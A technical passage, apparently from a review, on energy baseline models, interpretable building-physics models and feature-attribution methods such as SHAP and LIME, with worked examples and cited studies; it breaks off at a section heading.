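Gradient boosting, the usual machine-learning alternative, builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Berkeley Lab (LBNL) offers both methods in its free software, according to its *Advanced Measurement & Verification (M&V) Research*. Granderson and colleagues listed no gradient boosting model among their ten. The closest combined a weekly average with two other tree methods, random forests and extremely randomised trees. They also included a deliberately naive "mean week" model, which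 ignores the weather and predicts, for example, that energy use next Tuesday at 3 pm will equal the average of all past Tuesdays at 3 pm.

| Trained on 12 months | Mean week | Time of week and temperature | Tree mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median CV(RMSE), 15-minute use | 22.80% | 20.16% | 18.06% |
| Median CV(RMSE), daily use | 16.91% | 12.69% | 11.72% |
| Median NMBE | −1.93% | −1.25% | −0.63% |
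| NMBE range for the middle half of buildings | −10.51% to 2.43% | −5.85% to 3.86% | −4.80% to 4.95% |
| Buildings with no prediction | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The tree mixture followed the daily pattern slightly better, but yearly error matters more for a payment based on a year's savings. The spread of yearly errors was almost the same for the tree mixture and the regression, about 9.7 percentage points across the middle half of buildings. The tree mixture also failed to produce a prediction for 26 buildings. It became less dependable with only three months of training data, when it under-predicted the year's energy use by more than 13% in a quarter of buildings, compared with about 5% for the regression. On this evidence, an analyst loses little by choosing the regression, the more readable model.

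The results do not settle the matter for gradient boosting, which may do better than the tree mixture. Both LBNL's regression and a gradient boosting model have been tested on the Efficiency Valuation Organization's online service, which uses data from 367 buildings, but the service's public list gives only the test dates and no scores.

The table also shows that the 25% limit is easy to meet. In the median building, a model that ignores the weather meets it even on a hidden year, which is normally harder to predict than the training year. Granderson and colleagues noted that the 2014 edition of ASHRAE's guideline used the same 25% limit for projects with a year of data after the efficiency measure and no uncertainty analysis.

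The yearly errors are more worrying. Since the test buildings had no known major efficiency measures, an ideal model would have shown savings close to zero. In a quarter of the buildings, the time-of-week-and-temperature model predicted at least 5.85% more energy use than the meter recorded. An analyst would have reported the difference as a saving about as large as the one from the office's new controls. Granderson and colleagues suggest that energy use in some buildings may really have fallen during the second year. Even so, a contractor could have been paid for a reduction that no efficiency measure had caused.

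### The case for relying on a tested model

Philosophers have defended using systems that work for reasons nobody understands. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London pointed out that doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials before anyone knew how. Medical theories about why a treatment ought to work have often been wrong. London concluded that carefully testing a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining its outputs.

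Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a related argument about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but they argued that a person can be justified in trusting its results if the process that produced them gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of this reliability can come from validation, checks on whether results hold when the assumptions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

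Baseline models meet these conditions unusually well. Researchers can test them on hundreds of buildings, shorten the training period to see how quickly accuracy falls, and compare each new tool with earlier ones on the same data. Engineers contribute expert knowledge when they choose the inputs. Explaining a single prediction would add little to this evidence and might mislead, because a wrong prediction can come with a plausible explanation.

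The usual objection to relying on accuracy tests is that they show reliability only under conditions like those tested. A drug trial in adults is weak evidence about infants. The years of data that Granderson and colleagues withheld for testing came from buildings that mostly operated as before. If something important changes during the savings period, a model's past accuracy is no longer strong evidence that its next prediction will be accurate.

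### When people leave the building

In the office example, the model predicted 1,000 MWh and the meter recorded 940 MWh, which suggests a saving of 60 MWh. But if a tenant moves out in the month the contractor installs the new controls, and the empty floor cuts consumption by 45 MWh, the correct baseline is 955 MWh and the controls saved only 15 MWh. If a new tenant had instead added 45 MWh, the correct baseline would have been 1,045 MWh and the saving 105 MWh, although the model's past accuracy would be the same.

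Standard checks on the model would not catch this. LBNL follows an ASHRAE rule that analysts should apply a baseline only where each input stays between 90% of its lowest and 110% of its highest value in the training data. In LBNL's example, the monthly average temperatures in the baseline period ran from 47.5 to 67.2 °F, so the model may be used from 42.8 to 73.9 °F. (Applying the rule in Celsius gives a different range, with an upper limit equivalent to 70.7 °F.) The office passes this check because its weather and hours of the week are within the range of the training data. But the model's prediction for Tuesday at 3 pm depended on people being at their desks, and because occupancy is not an input, the check cannot detect that they have gone.

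An explanation of the prediction probably would not have helped. A faithful one would correctly attribute the 1,000 MWh to temperature and time of week, but it would not reveal the empty floor. The list of inputs, which LBNL's documentation rules already require, is more useful because it shows the engineer that the model does not use occupancy. The FEMP draft goes further and tells analysts to name every variable that affects energy use, whether or not the model includes it. Someone then has to check whether any of the missing variables changed.

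IPMVP treats the number of occupants as a "static factor", which analysts expect to stay the same but must monitor. If it changes, they calculate a non-routine adjustment, which here would be 45 MWh. LBNL recommends asking whether the event is large enough to matter, whether it is temporary, and whether it adds or removes load. Analysts may delete the data from a temporary event, up to a quarter of the total. They can also look for events by plotting cumulative savings and checking for a sudden bend. But if a tenant leaves in the month of the installation, the plot shows no separate bend, and the engineer would have to learn of the departure from the lease or a site visit.

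If occupancy varies routinely, the analyst can make it an input. Suppose the model's training data covered 400 to 500 people and the building now holds 250. The range rule flags this because 250 is below 360, which is 90% of 400. The type of model also matters. A regression extends its straight line down to 250 people, whereas a model built from ordinary decision trees treats 250 much as it would treat 400, because none of its branches divides the data below that point. Neither prediction has been tested, but an engineer can at least read the energy use per person from the regression and ask whether the lights and fans on an empty floor switch off.

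If staff can switch the new controls off, IPMVP lets analysts alternate periods with the controls on and off and compare the meter readings. Analysts don't need a baseline model as long as occupancy and weather are the same in both periods.

### Decisions that accuracy tests can support

Accuracy tests can be enough for choosing between baseline tools if the test buildings resemble those where the tool will be used. A utility can make that choice without seeing a vendor's algorithm. Accuracy tests are also enough for short-term load forecasts, because the operator can check them against the meter within a day or so and stop relying on the model if its forecasts are bad.

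A utility that pays for savings across hundreds of buildings can also rely heavily on accuracy tests. Many of the errors caused by tenants moving in and out cancel across the buildings. Errors shared by all the buildings do not cancel, and most of the ten models tended to overpredict. The utility can estimate that bias from similar buildings without efficiency measures and subtract it. The same comparison would capture the effect of a general move to working from home, if it affected both groups equally.

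In a contract for a single building, the model's error cannot be offset by errors in other buildings. Payment can be based on an opaque model if the saving is much larger than the model's error on data it was not trained on, the inputs stay within the training range, and someone has kept a record of changes in the building. The third condition does not depend on the model and takes the most effort to meet. The FEMP draft suggests that whole-building analysis is often best for the first two or three years, after which the parties can switch to measuring the new equipment directly.

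The uncertainty should also be small relative to the saving. Berkeley Lab regards an uncertainty of up to 25% of the saving as good and says that 25% to 50% may be acceptable. An uncertainty of 20 MWh on the office's 60 MWh saving would be 33%, which falls in the second range. But Berkeley Lab also found that the standard formulas tend to underestimate uncertainty, especially for hourly models, so it is safer to judge uncertainty by the model's errors on a year of data withheld from it.

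Accuracy alone is much less useful when a decision depends on why the model produced its output. A model may predict a chiller's power use to within 2% without showing a technician whether to clean the tubes or recalibrate the flow meter. Similarly, a building's meter cannot record what a rejected retrofit would have saved, so even a perfect record of predicting energy use would not settle the choice between insulation and a new boiler.

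## Models that can be read directly

If a decision depends on why a model produced its output, an engineer can choose a model simple enough to read. Such models include change-point regressions and additive models for energy use, resistance-capacitance models for room temperature, and diagnostic Bayesian networks for equipment faults. The engineer can compare individual numbers or curves in each model with their own knowledge of the building.

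### Change-point regression

On warm days, a gas-heated office burns a fairly steady amount of gas for hot water. Below a certain outdoor temperature, it burns more for each degree of cold. A change-point regression represents this as two straight lines that meet:

E = β₀ + β₁ × max(0, T_b − T)

E is the day's energy use, T is the average outdoor temperature, β₀ is the base load, T_b is the change point, and β₁ is the extra energy used per degree below T_b. The software tries many change points, fits the lines for each one and keeps the best fit. The model for a building with electric heating and cooling needs a second slope and change point.

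Suppose the fit gives a base load of 200 kWh a day, a slope of 48 kWh a day per degree and a change point of 15 °C. On a day at 5 °C, the model predicts 200 + 48 × 10 = 680 kWh. The slope equals 2 kW per degree, so with a 90% efficient boiler the building loses 1.8 kW of heat per degree. The thermostats are set to 20 °C, but the heating starts only below 15 °C. People, computers, lights and sunshine must therefore supply the heat for the other five degrees, which is 5 × 1.8 = 9 kW. An engineer can check whether that is reasonable for the number of people and machines in the office. If next year's fit has the same slope but a change point of 18 °C, the cause is more likely to be a higher thermostat setting or fewer people in the office than worse insulation.

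The model's estimates are wrong when energy use other than heating also varies with the seasons. In a school that closes for the summer, the fitted base load will be too low, and some of the energy used for hot water in term time will be counted as heating. The slope also depends on both the building's heat loss and its boiler's efficiency. A loss of 1.8 kW per degree with a 90% efficient boiler gives the same slope as a loss of 1.6 kW per degree with an 80% efficient one, so an engineer cannot tell from the regression whether to replace the boiler or insulate the walls.

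### Additive models

The time-of-week-and-temperature regression in the previous section adds two effects. A generalised additive model does the same for any number of inputs:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that the software fits to the data and an engineer can plot. For a shop on a hot Sunday afternoon, the engineer might read off an average load of 120 kW, plus 30 kW for the temperature and 15 kW for the hour, minus 5 kW for the day of the week, which makes 160 kW. This sum is the whole computation, so it faithfully explains the prediction.

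Explainable Boosting Machines, developed at Microsoft, are additive models built from many small decision trees. Each tree uses only one input, and training takes the inputs in turn, so the software can add all the trees for one input into a single curve. It can also fit terms for pairs of inputs, which engineers view as coloured grids. The shop's model might need a term for temperature and opening hours, because hot weather adds little to the load when the air conditioning is off.

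An engineer should look for curves with odd shapes. If the predicted cooling load drops as the outdoor temperature rises from 30 to 33 °C, the data may contain very few days that hot, or the chiller may have reached its limit. An additive model misses any interaction it has no term for, and curves built from trees stay flat beyond the range of the training data. A model with 60 curves is also hard to follow, even though each curve is simple.

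### Resistance-capacitance models

A resistance-capacitance model treats a room like a simple electrical circuit. The walls resist the flow of heat, and the air, furniture and walls store it. The heat balance is

C × (change in T per hour) = (T_out − T) / R + Q

where T is the room temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature, Q is the heating power in kW, R is the thermal resistance in °C per kW and C is the heat capacity in kWh per °C. Engineers fit R and C to measured temperatures.

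Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, used two rules of thumb for a bedroom in a Swiss test apartment. Full heating power warms the room by 1 °C in 2 hours, and when it is 25 °C colder outside, the unheated room cools by 1.5 °C in 6 hours. Suppose full power is 1 kW, and treat the 1 °C as the effect of the heating alone. Then

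C = 1 kW × 2 h / 1 °C = 2 kWh per °C.

The unheated room cools by 0.25 °C an hour, so it loses 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 kW, and

R = 25 °C / 0.5 kW = 50 °C per kW.

A thermal resistance of 50 °C per kW means the room loses 20 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, a figure an engineer can compare with the areas and specifications of the walls and windows. If the room is at 21 °C and it is −4 °C outside, the loss is 0.5 kW. With 1 kW of heating and a heat capacity of 2 kWh per °C, an hour of full heating then raises the temperature by about (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 °C.

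Suppose that on another night the heating meter reads zero and it is −4 °C outside, but the room warms from 21 °C by 0.1 °C in an hour. The heat balance becomes 2 × 0.1 = −25 / R, so R = −125 °C per kW. A negative resistance would mean that heat flows through the wall from the freezing air outside into the warm room, which is impossible. The engineer therefore knows to look for a source of heat that the model must be missing, such as a warmer living room next door or a leaking heating valve.

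When Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) modelled three rooms of the same apartment in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, ordinary least squares gave physically impossible values, so they had to use another fitting method. A separate regression on past temperatures gave one room a negative coefficient for heating, and the researchers could see from that one number that more heating lowered the predicted temperature.

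A model with one resistance and one capacity is crude, but adding more resistances and capacities often makes predictions worse because the extra values are hard to fit. Sunlight is also awkward to include. For the three rooms, the researchers had to calculate the sunlight on the windows from the sun's position and the direction the façade faces.

### Neural networks with a physical guarantee

Di Natale and colleagues designed physically consistent neural networks to keep the heat balance and leave the difficult effects to a neural network. In the version for several rooms, the prediction for the next 15-minute step is

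next T = T + f(x) + a × u − b × (T − T_out) − c × (T − T_next door)

where u is the heating power and f is a neural network whose inputs x are sunshine and the time. Cooling has its own constant in place of a. The last three terms form a resistance-capacitance model. For the bedroom above, a is 0.25 h / C = 0.125, and b is 0.25 h / (R × C) = 0.0025.

An extra kilowatt during one step changes the prediction j steps later by (1 − b − c)^(j−1) × a. If c is also 0.0025, the room is 0.125 °C warmer after 15 minutes and still about 0.08 °C warmer a day later. The effect cannot be negative if a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1. During training, the software keeps the constants positive by writing each as an exponential. The guarantee therefore holds in weather absent from the training data. It depends on keeping the heating power and the room and outdoor temperatures out of f, because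 the network could otherwise reverse the effect.

The guarantee covers only the direction of the effects of heating, cooling, outdoor temperature and the temperature next door, not their size, so a model in which heating has almost no effect would satisfy it. It also does not cover f, which could predict that sunshine cools the room unless the designers added another constraint. In the 2021 version, an engineer can read the four constants in the heat balance but not f, which has more than three million weights, judging by the layer sizes. The constants could still mislead, because f receives the month and the hour, which help predict the outdoor temperature, and it may absorb part of that temperature's effect.

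Other physics-informed networks have no such guarantee. Their training penalises physically wrong behaviour, but a network can still behave wrongly if that improves its accuracy. Di Natale and colleagues tested a network with a heavy penalty and found that it responded in the wrong direction as often as an ordinary one, although its responses were smaller. *Opening the Black Box* (Liguori, Quintana and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty based on a heat balance in a network that fills gaps in building data. The fitted coefficients for outdoor temperature, heating and cooling help an engineer judge whether the filled-in values are physically consistent. The penalty did not significantly reduce the error.

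### Diagnostic Bayesian networks

A diagnostic Bayesian network is a diagram of faults and symptoms, with an arrow from each fault to the symptoms it can cause. Each fault has a prior probability, and each symptom has a table of how often it appears with and without the faults. The software then applies Bayes' theorem:

P(fault | symptom) = P(symptom | fault) × P(fault) / P(symptom)

Many air-handling units have a heat recovery wheel, which transfers heat from the air leaving a building to the air coming in. If the outdoor air is at 0 °C, the air returning from the rooms is at 22 °C and the incoming air leaves the wheel at 11 °C, the wheel's efficiency is 11 / 22 = 50%. Suppose that this is low for the wheel, that 5% of wheels are stuck at any time, and that low efficiency appears with 90% of stuck wheels and 10% of working ones. The probability that this wheel is stuck is

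0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%.

If the heating valve is also unusually far open, and this happens with 80% of stuck wheels and 20% of working ones, the probability rises to 65%. This assumes that the two symptoms are independent once we know the state of the wheel. A technician who thinks 5% is too high can change it and see the effect.

*Diagnostic Bayesian network in building energy systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers and describes interpretability as one of the advantages of diagnostic Bayesian networks. Another is that engineers can add a component without retraining the whole model. The review contrasts these networks with simple rules, whose yes-or-no answers can conflict when sensors are inaccurate.

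The available sensors limit what such a network can diagnose. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for heat recovery ventilation using 4S3F method*, introduced faults into an air-handling unit in a Dutch office building. Their network correctly diagnosed 15 of 17 faults with a rich set of sensors, 9 with a standard set and 4 with a limited set. Of the 18 Dutch units they surveyed, 14 lacked at least one sensor that the guidelines recommend, so many buildings could not match the best result. In some cases, extra sensors gave conflicting evidence and made the diagnosis worse.

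The probability tables also rest on a simplification. A full table for a symptom with five possible causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of faults. Wang and colleagues used Noisy-OR, which needs only five because it assumes that each fault causes the symptom independently. Noisy-OR therefore cannot represent a second fault that makes a symptom less likely, which can happen in a real unit when, for example, a biased temperature sensor hides the effect of a stuck valve.

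Only part of the network can be read directly. Two of its 19 symptoms compare a measurement with the prediction of a gradient boosting model. One of them appears when the heating valve's position is too far from the predicted position. A technician can see how much this symptom raised the probability of a fault, but not how the boosting model predicted the valve's position.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

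Articles on explainable AI often include a diagram that plots accuracy against interpretability. Linear regression and decision trees are at the readable but inaccurate end, and neural networks are at the opposite end.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and readability. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as floor area or water flow, a carefully built readable model often performs about as well as an opaque one. Readability can even improve accuracy, because analysts who notice a strange coefficient can correct the data. Rudin accepted that finding such a model may take more work and expertise. She also objected to relying on post-hoc explanations, since an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary.

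*Leveraging explainable AI for informed building retrofit decisions* (Leuthe, Mirlach and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the University of Augsburg, compared four models that predict a house's annual energy use per square metre from 22 inputs. The data covered 25,000 German one- and two-family houses, of which 20,421 remained after cleaning. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the remaining houses and tested them on the other 20%. One of the models was QLattice, a program that searches for a formula that fits the data.

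| Model | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 43.67 | 27.9% |
| Decision tree | 45.33 | 29.7% |
| QLattice | 45.49 | 30.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.55 | 29.8% |

The neural network's error was about 4% lower than those of the readable models, a statistically significant difference. Leuthe and colleagues take this as support for the usual trade-off between accuracy and readability. But all four models were wrong by nearly 30% on average, and the data lacked information about the occupants and some of the insulation. An owner would probably gain more from better data than from switching to the neural network. The study did not include an additive model, which might have narrowed the gap.

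Leuthe and colleagues also asked 137 people to rate how well they understood and trusted each model or explanation, from 1 to 7. The decision tree scored highest (5.21) and the QLattice formula lowest (4.28). Most participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning and apparently did not find a formula very readable.

Readable models lose more accuracy when they predict room temperature over several days. The next table gives average errors from the two studies of the Swiss apartment. The readable model is a resistance-capacitance model for the bedroom and a similar linear model for the three rooms.

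| Prediction | Readable model | Physically consistent network | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, 1 hour ahead | 0.19 °C | 0.31 °C | not given |
| Bedroom, 24 hours ahead | 0.93 °C | 0.77 °C | not given |
| Bedroom, 72 hours ahead | 1.48 °C | 0.88 °C | not given |
| Three rooms, average over three days | 1.79 °C | 1.17 to 1.25 °C | 1.27 °C |

The readable model was better one hour ahead, partly because the network first predicts the previous three hours and so may start from a slightly wrong temperature. By the third day, the readable model's error was much larger. In the three rooms, it was about 40% above the ordinary neural network's. The regression with the negative heating coefficient had an error of 1.35 °C, much lower than the linear model's.

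These figures probably favour the networks a little, because the researchers used the validation data to choose the networks' final weights. The apartment's east façade is also entirely windows, so sunshine, which simple models handle poorly, affects it unusually strongly.

The ordinary network also has a serious fault that the 1.27 °C figure does not show. When Di Natale and colleagues set the input for one room to heating, cooling or no power, the network predicted almost the same temperatures each time, and sometimes lower ones with heating than with cooling. It had learned how the rooms behave under their existing controls. That may be enough for a forecast, but an engineer could not use the network to test a new heating schedule.

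On this evidence, readable models lose little accuracy when predicting annual energy use, which agrees with the results for commercial buildings in the previous section. They can lose a lot when predicting room temperatures several days ahead. The physically consistent networks recovered that accuracy, but they contain a large part that nobody can read.

### When a readable model misleads

The linear model of the three rooms was consistent with the laws of physics, but it too failed to capture any significant effect of heating. Di Natale and colleagues suspect the data, because every controller used in the apartment had tried to keep the rooms comfortable and had therefore reacted to the weather in much the same way.

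In the bedroom example, this happens if a thermostat holds the room at exactly 21 °C. With R at 50 °C per kW, the heating supplies 0.5 kW when it is −4 °C outside and 0.3 kW when it is 6 °C. The room temperature never changes, so the left side of the heat balance is zero for any value of C. Capacities of 2 and 20 kWh per °C both fit the data perfectly, but an extra kilowatt for two hours would warm the room by about 1 °C with the first and 0.1 °C with the second. Statisticians call a parameter unidentifiable when the data cannot determine its value, as with C here. Another year of data under the same thermostat would not determine C, and neither would an accuracy test on that year. Real thermostats let the temperature drift a little, so real data contain some information about C, but often not much.

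Correlated inputs cause a similar problem in regressions and additive models. Suppose that in a shop's records each extra degree of outdoor temperature came with 20 watts per square metre more sunshine. A model that adds 6 kW to the cooling load per degree and nothing for sunshine fits as well as one that adds 4 kW per degree and 0.1 kW for each watt per square metre, since 20 × 0.1 = 2. An engineer who reads the first model would conclude that outside blinds are useless, while the second suggests that they would reduce the cooling load. Both models are readable, but the engineer cannot tell from the records which is right.

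Engineers can check for this problem by fitting the model to several different parts of the data. If the error stays about the same while the coefficients change a lot, the data do not determine them. The shop then needs records from hot, cloudy days and cool, sunny ones. For the bedroom, someone has to switch the heating on and off for a few days on a schedule that does not depend on the weather, and measure how fast the room warms.

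## Attributing a prediction to its inputs

When a vendor supplies only a neural network, or an opaque model predicts much better than a readable one, engineers usually use feature attribution. Most attribution methods vary the inputs and record how the output changes, so the scores depend on how the inputs are varied.

For example, a simple model might predict a building's heating load as 1 W per square metre per kelvin (K), times the floor area, times the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. (A difference of 1 K equals a difference of 1 °C.) For a floor area of 2,000 square metres and a temperature difference of 20 K, the model predicts 40 kW.

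### Scores for a whole model

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one input among the records. Suppose the records show that a building of 1,000 square metres used 10 kW at a temperature difference of 10 K, and one of 2,000 square metres used 40 kW at 20 K. The model predicts both values exactly. If the analyst swaps the two temperature differences, the model predicts 20 kW for each building. The errors are 10 and 20 kW, so the importance of the temperature difference is their average, 15 kW. In practice, analysts shuffle thousands of records several times.

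Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one input. The analyst sets the temperature difference to 10 K in every record, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. For the two buildings, the average is 15 kW at 10 K and 30 kW at 20 K, a rise of 1.5 kW per kelvin. This average doesn't show that the small building's load rises by 1 kW per kelvin and the large one's by 2 kW.

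Both methods give global explanations, so neither can explain a single alarm.

### Fitting a line around one prediction

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. The software makes many altered copies of the case and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a linear equation to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this equation are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

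L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, π is the weighting by closeness, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple.

If the copies all lie very close to the 40 kW case, the fitted equation is approximately

load in kW = 40 + 0.02 × (area − 2,000) + 2 × (temperature difference − 20).

At 1,900 square metres and 19 K, the equation gives 36 kW and the model predicts 36.1 kW. At 1,000 square metres and 10 K, the equation gives zero, but the model predicts 10 kW. The equation is reliable only near the original case, and someone has to decide how far from that case it can be used.

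In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out that LIME's weighting and penalty are rules of thumb. As a result, the contributions may not add up to the prediction. The random choice of copies can also change the explanation from one run to the next, and researchers have measured this effect.

### Sharing out a difference

Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP as an alternative. It takes the difference between the model's prediction for the case being explained and its prediction for a reference case, and divides that difference among the inputs. The rule for dividing it comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to share a joint payoff among players.

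Suppose the reference is a building of 1,000 square metres at 10 K, for which the model predicts 10 kW. The attributions to the two inputs must then add up to 30 kW. If the area changes first, it raises the prediction from 10 to 20 kW, and the temperature change adds the other 20 kW. If the temperature changes first, it adds 10 kW and the area adds 20 kW. The Shapley value is the average of an input's contributions over both orders, which is 15 kW for each input.

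For any number of inputs M, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when those inputs have their actual values and the rest come from the reference. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are ½, and the score for area is

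½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 20) = 15 kW.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The scores must add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction. An input missing from the case must score zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score must not fall. The proof assumes a particular method of filling in missing inputs, and several methods are possible.

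### The choice of reference

A different reference gives different scores for the same 40 kW prediction:

| Reference | Prediction for the reference | Score for area | Score for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m², 10 K | 10 kW | 15 kW | 15 kW |
| 2,000 m², 10 K | 20 kW | 0 kW | 20 kW |
| 1,000 m², 20 K | 20 kW | 20 kW | 0 kW |

All three rows are correct. With the reference of 2,000 square metres and 10 K, the scores explain why the building needs more heat today than on a milder day. Area scores zero because the building has not changed size, even though doubling its area would double the load. With the reference of 1,000 square metres and 20 K, the scores explain why this building needs more heat than a smaller one in the same weather.

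SHAP software often uses many reference cases, known as background data, and averages the scores. If the 1,000 and 2,000 square metre buildings at 10 K are equally common in the background data, area receives 7.5 kW and temperature 17.5 kW. Analysts often use a sample of the training data as the background. For an alarm on a chiller in January, outdoor temperature might then score highly because January is colder than the average month. A better background for the technician would be the same chiller running without faults in similar weather and at a similar load.

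### Calculating the scores

The formula needs v(S) for every possible set of inputs. Two inputs have four sets, 13 have 8,192, and 30 have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for every model.

One approximation is to draw random orders of the inputs, switch the inputs from their reference values to their actual ones in each order, and average the changes. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The weight of a set with s inputs is

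(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of different sets of that size. With 13 inputs, a set containing only one input has 462 times the weight of a set containing six. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than random orders for similar accuracy.

Some models allow shortcuts for calculating the scores. If a model is linear and its inputs are independent, each score is the input's coefficient times the difference between its value and its background average. For example, if each kelvin of temperature difference adds 2 kW, and today's difference is 20 K compared with an average of 12 K, the temperature difference has a score of 2 × (20 − 12) = 16 kW. For models made of decision trees, Tree SHAP calculates the scores quickly by using the trees' branches.

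### Breaking or preserving correlations

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to supply a value. Suppose the outdoor temperature is set at 35 °C and the software must fill in the cooling load. The interventional, or marginal, approach takes a load from any background case, perhaps one from a January night, which breaks the correlation between the two inputs. The conditional, or observational, approach preserves the correlation by using only loads that occur at about 35 °C. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional approach, but several of their approximations break correlations by treating the inputs as independent.

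The choice can decide whether an unused input gets any credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows this with a model that uses only one of two correlated inputs. In a chiller plant, this could be a fault detector that ignores the cooling load and returns 1 when the condenser is hot and 0 otherwise. Suppose the condenser is hot in half the records, and the load is high in 90% of those and low in 90% of the others. When the condenser is hot and the load is high, the detector returns 1, compared with its average of 0.5.

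If the software breaks the correlation, the condenser temperature receives the whole 0.5 and the load receives nothing. If it preserves the correlation, knowing that the load is high raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. The load then receives

½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.2

and the condenser temperature receives 0.3. A technician who saw these scores might check a load sensor that had no effect on the alarm.

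Breaking correlations also has a drawback, which is that it can create artificial cases well outside the training data, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows in an example with two correlated inputs. A chiller model may never have been trained on a 35 °C afternoon with a January load, so its output for that case could be almost anything, but that output still affects the scores. Preserving correlations avoids such cases. But as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, it requires another model of how the inputs depend on each other, and any mistakes in that model will distort the scores.

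Researchers disagree about whether to break or preserve correlations between inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended breaking them for almost all uses, because preserving them confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred to preserve them in risk management, because unrealistic cases can give correlated inputs implausibly large scores. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the better choice depends on the application. They found that one worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

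The same reasoning applies to energy. A technician investigating an alarm needs to know which readings the model used, so breaking the correlations between inputs is usually better, as long as the artificial cases this creates are not too strange. A researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a material's conductivity may prefer to preserve the correlations. Neither choice is enough to show what a retrofit would save.

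### Benchmarking offices with SHAP

Energy Star, a rating system used in the United States and Canada, compares a building's energy use with that of similar buildings. A regression predicts how much energy the building would normally use from five to seven inputs, such as its size, opening hours and number of workers. Energy Star divides the actual use by the prediction and converts the ratio to a score from 1 to 100. Buildings that score 75 or more are eligible for certification.

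In *EnergyStar++*, Arjunan, Poolla and Miller (2019) tried to make the prediction more accurate and explain it. They used survey data on 1,812 US buildings of six types, and also tested their approach on public records from New York and Seattle. They compared the ordinary regression with regressions that included interactions between inputs, and with XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program. The best XGBoost model reduced the error by an average of 13.7%. A regression with interactions among up to three inputs reduced it by 7.0%, so an analyst could get about half the improvement while still using regression.

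However, interactions make a regression harder to read because a single coefficient no longer shows an input's whole effect. In the simpler version for offices, which includes interactions between pairs of inputs, the coefficient for workers is about −21,400, which alone would suggest that extra workers reduce energy use. The model also adds about 268 per worker for each percentage point of floor area with cooling. In a fully cooled office, this comes to about +26,800 per worker and outweighs the negative coefficient. The total also depends on interactions with floor area, opening hours and climate.

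Arjunan and colleagues used SHAP to explain the XGBoost predictions for two small offices. The average prediction for energy use per unit of floor area was 16.9.

| | Office open 40 hours a week | Office open 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +1.23 | +1.38 |
| Opening hours | −0.87 | +7.00 |
| Workers | −2.47 | −1.70 |
| Computers | −2.62 | +0.74 |
| Not a bank | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Share of floor area cooled | +0.66 | +1.11 |
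| Climate | −0.73 | −0.75 |
| Prediction | 11.8 | 24.5 |

The scores add up to the predictions, apart from rounding. An input's score also depends on the other inputs. The offices have 17 and 35 computers, far below the average of 330, but the number of computers lowers one prediction and raises the other. Arjunan and colleagues attribute the increase to that office's small floor area. Its long opening hours may also contribute, because SHAP divides the effect of an interaction among the inputs involved.

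Each prediction estimates how much energy such an office would normally use, and Energy Star judges efficiency by comparing that estimate with actual use. Arjunan and colleagues therefore err in describing the first office as efficient and the second as inefficient because their predictions are below and above the average. If the second office actually used 20, it would use 18% less than predicted, despite being open day and night. If the first used 14, it would use 19% more than predicted. The SHAP scores explain only the predictions, so an owner who read the +7.00 as waste might look for savings in the wrong place.

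Arjunan and colleagues did not test the explanations with building managers or owners, and suggested this as future work.

### Explaining faults in an air-handling unit

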